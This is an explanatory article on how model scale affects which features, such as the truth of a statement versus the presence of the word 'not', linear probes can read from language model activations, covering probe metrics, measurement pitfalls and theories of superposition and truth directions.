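# How scaling changes which features are linearly accessible in language models

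## What it means for a feature to be linearly accessible

A language model converts a text into long lists of numbers before it produces any output. These numbers reflect many properties of the text, such as its length, its language, whether it contains a given word, and whether it states something true. Researchers call such a property a feature, and they call a feature linearly accessible if a classifier that does little more than take a weighted sum of the numbers can predict it. Some features are much more accessible than others, and a feature that is hard to read in a small model may be easy to read in a large one. Developers often train a model on examples that fit several rules at once, and it is plausible that the model learns whichever rule depends on the most accessible feature.

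### Inside a language model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers, often several dozen. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes this processing. Each layer computes an internal state, called an activation, for every token position. Attention, one of the two operations inside a layer, lets the activation at a position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The model produces its next token from the activation at the last position after the final layer. Researchers commonly read activations at the last position because it is the only one that the whole text can affect.

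An activation is a vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it, in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the incoming vector, Attn(h) is what attention adds, and MLP(h′) is what a small network adds, working on each position separately. (The formulas omit some rescaling.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Since the layers only add to the stream, what an early layer writes can still be there at the end, even if no later computation uses it.

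Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The "8B" means that it has about eight billion parameters. Parameters are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input, whereas activations change with each text. "Model size" here means parameter count. Larger models in a family usually also have more layers and a greater width, so a classifier that reads their activations has more numbers to work with.

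Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as dialogues with a helpful assistant or statements labeled "true" or "false".

### Reading a feature with a linear probe

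A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a model's frozen activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points of a network: they take a reading and leave the model as it was. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activation h for each, and fits the weights w and the constant b in

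p = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h multiplies each entry of the activation by its own weight and adds up the products, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations. A text gets a positive score if its activation lies far enough along that direction.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Imagine a model of width 2 that produces these activations for four statements:

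| Statement | False? | Contains "not"? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | no | no | (0, 0) |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | yes | no | (1, 0) |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | no | yes | (0, 3) |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | yes | yes | (1, 3) |

With w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5, the scores w · h + b are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which are positive only for the two false statements. With w = (0, 1) and b = −1.5, the scores are −1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which are positive only for the two statements that contain "not". Both features are therefore linearly accessible in this model.

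In real models, linear accessibility is a matter of degree. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score depends on how the feature is read out as well as on the model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a single axis found without training a classifier separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.938, while a full linear probe on the same activations reached 0.989. Accessibility also depends on how many labeled examples a probe needs, which some measures, such as description length, take into account.

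Whether a feature is linearly accessible also depends on how it is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes on the same model and board for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. The survey concludes that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right.

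### Present, readable, salient, used

A good probe score is not enough to answer all four of these separate questions about a feature: whether the information is in the activations at all, whether a linear probe can read it, how much of the activations' variation it accounts for, and whether the model's output depends on it.

Information can be present without being linearly readable. Suppose that at an early layer the first coordinate is instead 1 if the statement contains "not", and the second is 1 if the city and the country do not belong together. The true statements then sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the false ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two coordinates together determine whether a statement is false, but no linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones. The scores of the two true statements add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two false ones, but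 a working probe would need one total to be negative and the other positive. A later layer can make falsity linearly accessible by combining the two coordinates and writing the result along a new direction.

A low probe score is poor evidence that a feature is absent, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but a person on the savannah could not recognize the lion from it in time. Each layer of a network works only on what the previous layer passes along, so it cannot add information about the input, but linear accessibility can still rise with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

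Something like the Paris example seems to happen in real language models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements without "not" in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On statements with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above every true one. This is what we would expect if those layers represented whether the city and country match but had not yet combined this with the "not". Probes from the middle layers also worked well on statements with "not".

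Salience is how much the activations vary along a feature's direction. In the table above, falsity moves an activation by 1 and "not" moves it by 3. Variance grows with the square of the distance, so "not" accounts for 90% of the variance and falsity for 10%, although a probe reads both without error. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measure this share in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by predicting the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. They trained small networks to report two features of a string of zeros and ones: the value of a single digit, and whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. But the easier feature, the single digit, explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the harder one only about 5%, according to *Representation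 biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

A feature that is easier to decode is not necessarily more salient. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded the speaker's identity from the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound being made with 70.3%. But speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity when the researchers reconstructed the activations from a list of features. They warn that such rankings depend partly on how richly each feature is described. They add that the two accuracies are not on a common scale, which makes it hard to compare how accessible the two features are.

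A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses a feature. One test is to erase the probe's direction from the activation, which in the toy model would turn (1, 3) into (0, 3), and see whether the output changes. If it changes, the model was probably relying on that direction, though the erasure may have damaged something else too. If it doesn't, the model may have a second copy of the feature elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. Laubrock gives a clear example of a readable feature that went unused. In six base models and their fine-tuned versions, probes could read almost perfectly whether a statement was true, with or without "not". But several of the base models gave poor answers about statements with "not" until fine-tuning brought their answers into line with what the probes could read.

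### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model on labelled examples to flag false statements. By an accident of data collection, every false statement in the training set contains the word "not" and no true statement does. The training set has many statements like those in the top and bottom rows of the table and none like those in the middle two.

The intended feature is the one that the people who built the training set want the model to act on, in this case falsity. Falsity is abstract because false statements may share no wording, form or topic. The presence of "not" is a surface cue, which one can detect from the words alone.

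The training data give no reason to prefer one rule over the other. Let f(x) = 1 if statement x is false, and g(x) = 1 if x contains "not". On every training example, f(x) and g(x) both equal the label, so a classifier that computes f has the same loss as one that computes g, and more data of the same kind would not change this. In the plane of the toy model, a vertical boundary between (0, 0) and (1, 3) sorts statements by falsity and a horizontal one sorts them by "not", and both classify every example correctly. Which rule the classifier learns must therefore depend on something other than fit to the labels, such as how easily training finds each rule, which may in turn depend on salience.

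The difference shows only on the kinds of statement missing from the training data. A model that has learned the surface cue will accept the false statement "The city of Paris is in Australia" and flag the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia". This is misgeneralization, in which a model behaves well on the training data but its behaviour on new inputs tracks an unintended feature. The model may have had a readable truth feature all along but learned to act on a different one.

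The example is artificial, but "not" has played this role in practice. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test in which a system sees a claim and a reason for it and must pick which of two further premises links them. BERT, a language model from Google, reached 77%, three points below untrained people. In 64% of the examples, only one of the two premises contained "not", and choosing that premise was right 61% of the time. BERT could score 71% without seeing the claim or the reason. When Niven and Kao added a negated copy of each example with the answers reversed, so that no such cue favoured either answer, BERT's best result dropped to 53%. The cue was far from perfect, but it still accounted for much of BERT's apparent success. Reliance on a cue could well be greater when it fits every label, as in the Paris example.

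### The question about size

As models grow, does the intended feature become more accessible relative to the surface cue in the same model? If so, do larger models fine-tuned on the ambiguous statements more often learn to flag falsity?

Truth becomes easier to read in larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that probe error (1 minus AUROC) on a truth task fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). Showing whether truth also becomes more accessible relative to a cue such as the word "not" requires measuring the cue's error too, and the answer can still depend on whether the errors are compared by difference or by ratio. If, hypothetically, the error for "not" fell from 0.02 to 0.001 over the same range, the difference between the two errors would shrink from 0.16 to 0.055, while their ratio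 would grow from 9 to 56. The gap between truth and the cue would narrow by the first measure and widen by the second.

Wu and Wei's data cannot be used for that second measurement because they deliberately removed the competing cue. They built their examples in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so that no probe could succeed by relying on other words, which makes the measurement of truth cleaner.

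A probe may learn the wrong rule if researchers don't guard against it, because its training labels can be as ambiguous as those used in fine-tuning. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes for harmful requests that relied on typical phrasing and trigger words. For Gemma-3-4b-it, accuracy on one collection of requests fell from 99.0% to 24.4% when the experimenters controlled for these patterns. A probe's advantage over a classifier that sees only the text can also vary between datasets. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for unsafe requests scored between 0.878 and 0.931 in four models, while the best text classifier scored 0.728. On a separately built set, the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and a text classifier scored 0.640. If a probe's score rises with model size, the gain may come from the intended feature,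 from cues such as phrasing, or from both.

Probe scores also have a ceiling. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a single truth direction in Qwen3-32B separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 1.0, both for statements that contain "not" and for those that don't. A probe for the word "not" would presumably do as well. Even so, the two features may not be equally accessible in any sense that matters for learning, because one may need far fewer labels or be far more salient.

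A probe score is at best a prediction of which feature a model will use after fine-tuning. A probe has to take the activations as they are, while fine-tuning can change them, so a feature that is hard to read beforehand may still end up determining the output. Larger models also differ in other ways, such as having more parameters to adjust and more knowledge from pre-training. If they did learn the intended rule more often, this alone would not show that accessibility was the cause. Testing that would require varying the accessibility of the two features while holding model size fixed.

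## How accessibility is measured across models of different sizes

Researchers use several measures to compare how accessible a feature is in models of different sizes, and these measures can lead to different conclusions about whether accessibility increases with size. For example, a probe may read a feature equally well in a small and a large model but need far more labels in the small one. It may also find a direction that affects the output of one model but not the other.

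### Accuracy and AUROC

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test texts that a probe classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on the cutoff between the two classes and on how common each class is. If 5% of statements are false, a probe that labels every statement true is 95% accurate. AUROC avoids both problems because it depends only on how the probe ranks the texts. Neither measure reflects how much training the probe needed.

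Probe accuracy can be a misleading measure of accessibility. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained small neural networks, rather than linear classifiers, to read each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict that. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was 93.7% accurate on the real labels and 96.3% accurate on the random ones, which makes the random labels look more accessible. The activation at that layer depends on the word but not on its context, so a probe cannot use it to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. A word's random label is the same in every context, so a probe can memorize it.

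Small differences in accuracy can also reverse when only the random seed, which sets a probe's starting point, changes. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second with one seed (97.48% vs. 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% vs. 97.48%).

### Description length

Voita and Titov propose counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and labels of a set of texts, and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without using a probe. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online description length:

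L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

Here K is the number of classes, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the activations and labels of the next block. A label takes 1 bit to encode if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.1 bits if the probability was 0.93.

As an example, take 80 statements and two probes on the same activations, one for whether a statement contains "not" and one for whether it is false. Suppose that within each block a probe gives every correct label the same probability:

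| Labels sent | Contains "not": probability | Bits | Is false: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | no probe yet | 10 | no probe yet | 10 |
| 11–20 | 0.84 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 0.93 | 2.1 | 0.71 | 9.9 |
| 41–80 | 0.93 | 4.2 | 0.93 | 4.2 |
| Total | | 18.8 | | 34.1 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 80 bits. The two probes do equally well on the last block, so a test at that point would show no difference between the features. But the labels for falsity take almost twice as many bits to encode as those for the other feature, because the falsity probe needed more labels to do as well.

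On ELMo's lowest layer, the description length was 173 kilobits for the real parts of speech and 302 for the random ones, so this measure ranked them correctly. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of them and description length for none.

Description length combines a probe's final accuracy with how quickly it learns, so a feature that the probe learns quickly but imperfectly can have the same description length as one it learns slowly but perfectly. The length also depends on the type of probe, the block sizes and the number of labels, so these must be the same for every model. Some later studies use the ratio of two features' description lengths to predict which one a model will rely on after fine-tuning.

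### Usable information and label counts

Description length includes the cost of finding a good probe. Usable information leaves that cost out and measures how well the best probe of a given type could do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where V is a class of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average number of bits per label that a predictor in V can achieve when it has X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X.

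Xu and colleagues motivate this with encrypted messages. An encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Decryption makes that information usable without adding any in the classical sense. The layers of a model can do something similar. In the earlier example of two coordinates that determine falsity only in combination, the activations carry one bit of information about falsity if half the statements are false. A linear probe can use none of it, since it can do no better than give every statement a probability of 0.5. Once a later layer combines the coordinates, a linear probe on that layer can use the whole bit.

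Researchers have to estimate usable information from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues show that the possible error typically shrinks with the square root of that number and grows with the complexity of V. If every model gets the same number of labels, the estimate may therefore be least reliable for the widest models.

A more practical measure is the number of labels a probe needs to reach a chosen error. In Wu and Wei's truth task, a probe that reads all layers needed 310,000 labels to reach an error of 0.20 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 480 in the largest. The number did not fall steadily with size, since the model with 3 billion parameters needed 3,100 labels and the one with 7 billion needed 6,200. The measure cannot be used to rank the models at a target error of 0.05, because none of them reached it even with a million labels.

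### Transfer and causal intervention

None of these measures shows whether a probe has found the intended feature or something correlated with it in the data. One check is to test the probe on texts built differently from its training set. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were more than 95% accurate in the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that they found something abstract, because the two topics have little in common apart from truth.

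The probes might still have detected how probable a text is rather than whether it is true, since true statements are often more probable. But the reverse can hold for statements with "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to tell probable from improbable text, and these did worse than chance on some datasets of statements with "not". When a probe fails to transfer, the cause is harder to identify. The model may have no shared feature, or the training data may have led the probe to the wrong direction.

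Another check is to intervene along the probe's direction, this time by adding it to the activations rather than erasing it. Marks and Tegmark asked the models to label statements TRUE or FALSE, and took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They then computed

effect = (d* − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

where d₀ is the average difference for false statements, d₁ the average for true statements, and d* the average for false statements after adding the probe's direction to their activations. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

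The result depends on how the probe finds its direction. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, looks for a direction that separates the two classes well. A mass-mean probe instead subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Suppose that the true statements sit at (2, 1) and (0, −1) and the false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Truth moves an activation by (2, 0), and another feature, unrelated to truth, moves it by (2, 2). The mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which is how truth changes the activation. It separates the classes imperfectly, since (0, −1) and (0, 1) get the same score. Logistic regression arrives at the direction (1, −1), which separates them perfectly because it cancels out the other feature. But adding (1, −1) to the false statement at (0, 1) gives (1, 0), where no statement sits, while adding (2, 0) gives (2, 1), a true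 statement. (For classifying new texts of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean probe for such overlap between features.)

The choice of probe can determine whether the truth direction appears to matter more or less in a larger model. For probes trained on statements about cities, the effect of the logistic-regression direction rose from 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model to 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model, while the effect of the mass-mean direction fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

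A large effect does not show that a direction represents truth. For example, the mass-mean direction for probable text had an effect of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, possibly because the test used statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability are closely correlated.

### Wider models give the probe more weights

The Qwen2.5 models range in width from 896 dimensions in the smallest to 8,192 in the largest, and a linear probe on one layer has one weight per dimension. A probe with at least as many weights as training texts can usually fit any labels, even random ones. With 5,000 training texts, this would be possible in the largest model but not in the smallest. Testing on new texts exposes most such overfitting, but it does not expose a probe that has memorized a label for each word if the same words appear in the test texts.

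Voita and Titov took their random parts of speech from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where Hewitt and Liang introduced them to detect this kind of memorization. Hewitt and Liang call the random version a control task and define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorize.

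Accounting for selectivity can also change how activations compare. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer relied more on the identity of the word, which is easier to read from that layer. Word identity could similarly affect a comparison between a small model and a large one.

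*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for looking nothing like natural language, since each word gets one label whatever its context, and argues that the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe rather than the activations. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because if word identity is easier to read in a larger model, control accuracy will rise and selectivity may fall, even though the feature of interest is no harder to read. Reporting accuracy on both the feature and the control task is therefore better than reporting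 only the difference.

For features of whole texts, researchers can shuffle labels instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help it recover an answer. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

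Probes' extra weights do not seem to explain why they do better in larger models. Wu and Wei estimated how many labels a one-layer truth probe needs to get halfway from chance-level error to its lowest error. The number of labels fell from 1,788 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15 in the largest, even though the probe had nine times as many weights in the largest model. One would expect a probe with more weights to need more labels.

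### Deeper models offer more layers to choose from

Testing every layer and reporting the best score gives a model with more layers more chances of a lucky result. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 24 layers and the largest has 80. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on data not used for the final score. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, did this with probes for the letters of words in 16 models, trying 12 evenly spaced layers in each. Reporting the best layer's score instead would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, and the gain was no larger in deeper models. The bias is small, but it could matter if two model sizes differ by only a percentage point or so.

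Reading only the last layer can exaggerate how much accessibility improves with model size. In Wu and Wei's truth task, the best layer was between 64 and 80% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model. Its error was 0.084 lower than the last layer's in the smallest model but only 0.018 lower in the largest.

Probes that read all layers at once have a different problem, because they get more input from a deeper model. Wu and Wei controlled for this by comparing three pairs of models that had the same number of layers but different sizes. The larger model's error was about 30% lower on average across six tasks, so depth cannot fully explain why larger models have lower error.

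### Bounded scores saturate

A surface cue that already has an AUROC of 0.99 in a small model has almost no room to improve, so a harder feature will appear to catch up as models grow. Many public datasets are easy enough to cause this problem. Of the 14 that Wu and Wei examined, 7 already gave an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels.

Harder test items, fewer training labels for the probe, and a logarithmic scale for probe error all make gains near the ceiling easier to see. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 appears as a halving of the error. But when the error is as small as 0.001, a few mislabelled test items can change the ratio between two models' errors a great deal.

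Saturation can also create trends in quantities derived from probe scores. Acharya and colleagues compared what probes could read about a word's letters with what the models answered. Once they accounted for saturation, the gap between the two showed no robust trend with model size.

### Single words can give the label away

Wu and Wei used a simple classifier to predict the labels in the same 14 public datasets from only the words and word pairs in each text. It reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00, so a probe trained on such data may also rely on the words.

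A word-only baseline shows how serious the problem is. Acharya and colleagues, for instance, report accuracy above that of the best predictor that sees only simple properties of the word. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a more formal version, conditional usable information, which is what a class of predictors can extract from the activations beyond what it gets from another variable, such as the surface cue.

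Wu and Wei try to remove the cue from the data by using minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical texts. In one pair, the true text says Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false text says he served in the United States Marine Corps. Each false ending is the true ending for someone else, so no ending should be typical of false statements.

The wording of a pair can still give away the right answer. One pair gives the first name of Genichi Kawakami as "Gen'ichi" or "Angelo", and the spelling is enough to pick the right one. On statements about first names, a classifier that saw only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85. Wu and Wei also had the AI model Claude write about half a million pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Editing reduced this difference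 to 7,377.

Minimal pairs make it easier to measure the intended feature, but comparing it with a surface cue requires texts in which the two vary independently, like the four statements about Paris, so that neither feature's probe can succeed by detecting the other feature.

### Larger models know more facts

A probe cannot detect whether a statement is true if the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. Larger models have learned more facts, so a truth probe may improve with size even if larger models represent the truth of familiar facts no more linearly than smaller ones. Testing only on items that every model gets right avoids this problem. Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements that their models were very likely to understand.

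Wu and Wei filtered the facts in their sycophancy dataset, in which an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim. They kept a pair of statements only if the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model classified both correctly. Probe error on this dataset still fell as model size increased, which suggests that greater knowledge does not fully explain the drop. But random guessing would get both statements right a quarter of the time, and Wu and Wei assumed without checking that the larger models had learned the same facts. Filtering can also make saturation worse, because it leaves only easy items.

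### A checklist for claims about relative accessibility

To show that an intended feature becomes more accessible relative to a surface cue as models grow, a study should do the following:

1. Measure both features in the same models and on the same texts, with each feature balanced against the other.
2. Use the same type of probe and the same numbers of labels and candidate layers for every model, and choose the layer on separate data.
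3. Report how well the probes predict random or shuffled labels, and how well a word-only classifier predicts the intended feature.
4. Check that every model knows the facts in the test items.
5. Avoid items on which either feature is close to the ceiling in the smallest model. Report both the difference and the ratio between the two errors, along with description lengths or results for several numbers of labels.
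6. Test the probes on differently built texts. If the claim is about what the model uses, intervene on the activations as well, with directions from more than one type of probe.
7. Include several sizes from more than one model family, and repeat the measurements with different seeds. Two sizes are not enough: in Wu and Wei's data, truth became harder to read between one pair of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, although it became easier over the full range.

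## Why larger models might represent abstract features more linearly

Larger models are wider and deeper, and they learn more facts in pre-training. Any of these differences could make features easier to read with a linear probe, but they may not help every feature equally. The proposed explanations concern how many dimensions the activations have, what next-token prediction rewards, and how directions form during training.

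### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these explanations build on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized this formulation. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which this is true of every feature a network uses, from a weak version, in which it is true of some. Known counterexamples refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and it does not specify which features become linear or whether model size matters.

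There is a simple reason to expect linear features in the last layer. A language model scores each possible next token y by multiplying the final activation h by a vector u for that token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens,

log [P(y₁) / P(y₂)] = h · (u₁ − u₂)

If a feature multiplies the odds of one token against another by a fixed factor, it must shift h by a fixed amount along u₁ − u₂. For example, whether a text is in French or English changes the odds of "le" against "the". But this holds for models of every size, and only for the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that the existing proofs are also limited to the last layer, although experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, for reasons nobody has yet explained.

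### Wider activations reduce interference

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can still store more than d features, if each feature is rarely active, by letting the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature also picks up others.

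For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A cutoff of 0.25 correctly identifies the active features in both cases. But if all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active.

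Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how much width a model needs to avoid this problem. They assume that the activation is a sum of feature directions aⱼ, each multiplied by the feature's value zⱼ. A probe bᵢ for feature i then gives

bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference. They require every reading to be within ε of the true value for any text with at most k active features out of m. A width of order k² log m is enough, and any solution needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k). A nonlinear decoder needs only order k log(m/k). A model can therefore store features as directions without all of them being linearly accessible.

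Garg and colleagues prove the first result with random directions, which meet the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m − ln δ)

With a million features, five active at once, an error below 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives a width of about 6,450. Doubling the number of features raises it only to about 6,720, but doubling the number active at once raises it to about 25,800. The required width therefore depends much more on how many features a single text activates than on how many the model can store.

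The width of the largest Qwen2.5 model (8,192) exceeds the first of these figures, but the width of the smallest (896) does not. The smallest model may still have enough room, because the formula guards against the worst case, in which all the interference points the same way. If feature directions are random and k other features are active, typical interference is only about √(k/d), where d is the model's width. For five features this is 0.075 in the smallest model and 0.025 in the largest, both small compared with a feature value of 1. Interference should matter mainly when a text activates many features at once or when the feature of interest is weak.

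In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how superposition changes with width by training toy networks to compress and reconstruct features that occurred with different frequencies. When the training settings discouraged superposition, the networks stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest, so widening a network mainly let it store rarer features. When the settings encouraged superposition, the networks stored nearly all features with some overlap. The squared overlaps then fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, and the loss fell with them. Four families of open language models matched this second pattern.

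Reduced interference probably does not fully explain why truth probes are more accurate in larger models. Suppose interference were the only source of error and behaved like Gaussian noise, and the number of active features stayed the same. Probe error would then fall from 0.18 at a width of 896 to about 0.003 at 8,192. Wu and Wei measured 0.056 at the larger width. Either something else limits the probes, such as facts that the model does not encode, or larger models have more features active at once.

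### Predicting text can reward a truth feature

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why next-token prediction would produce a truth feature in particular. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

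They support this premise with labels for events in 2,913 news articles. Among pairs of events from the same article, 0.09% had both events labeled "certain-false", about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is weak evidence, because such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is accurate. In an accurate report that a minister did not resign, the resignation would be labeled "certain-false".

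Their toy data consist of sequences such as "France Paris Italy Rome", in which each subject is followed by an attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing whether the first pair is true helps to predict the last word. If there are many possible attributes, the saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per sequence. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

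A simplified one-layer transformer shows how the model can compute truth. Suppose it has memorized which capital belongs to which country, and let each name stand for its own direction. Attention then adds the following vectors to the residual stream:

- for "France": Paris − France
- for "Paris": France − Paris
- for "Rome": Italy − Rome

After "France Paris" these additions cancel. After "France Rome" they leave Paris − France + Italy − Rome, so the false pair produces a longer vector. Layer normalization then rescales every vector to the same length, which shrinks the remaining components more after a false pair. One of these components marks the word's position and is the same for every sequence before normalization. If this component starts at 1, and the vector's squared length is 2 for true pairs and 3 for false ones, normalization changes the component to 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58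 for false ones. A linear probe can distinguish true pairs from false ones using this component alone. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, true and false pairs are not linearly separable in this model's output at the first attribute.

They then trained a one-layer model in full, with 512 subjects, a width of 256 and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, it gave the correct attribute in over 99% of true sequences. It was just as confident of the correct attribute in false sequences, even though a random attribute followed. A linear probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, and did so quite abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false pair. When 99.9% of sequences were true, this second phase came later, as one might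 expect from the smaller reduction in loss.

Width mattered little in these experiments. Across different numbers of facts, a truth direction formed at every width tested except 32, the smallest. If the same holds in language models, size should matter mainly because larger models store more facts.

The researchers found the same two phases in small transformers trained on English sentences. But they trained the models on one relation at a time, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that a single direction would cover different topics.

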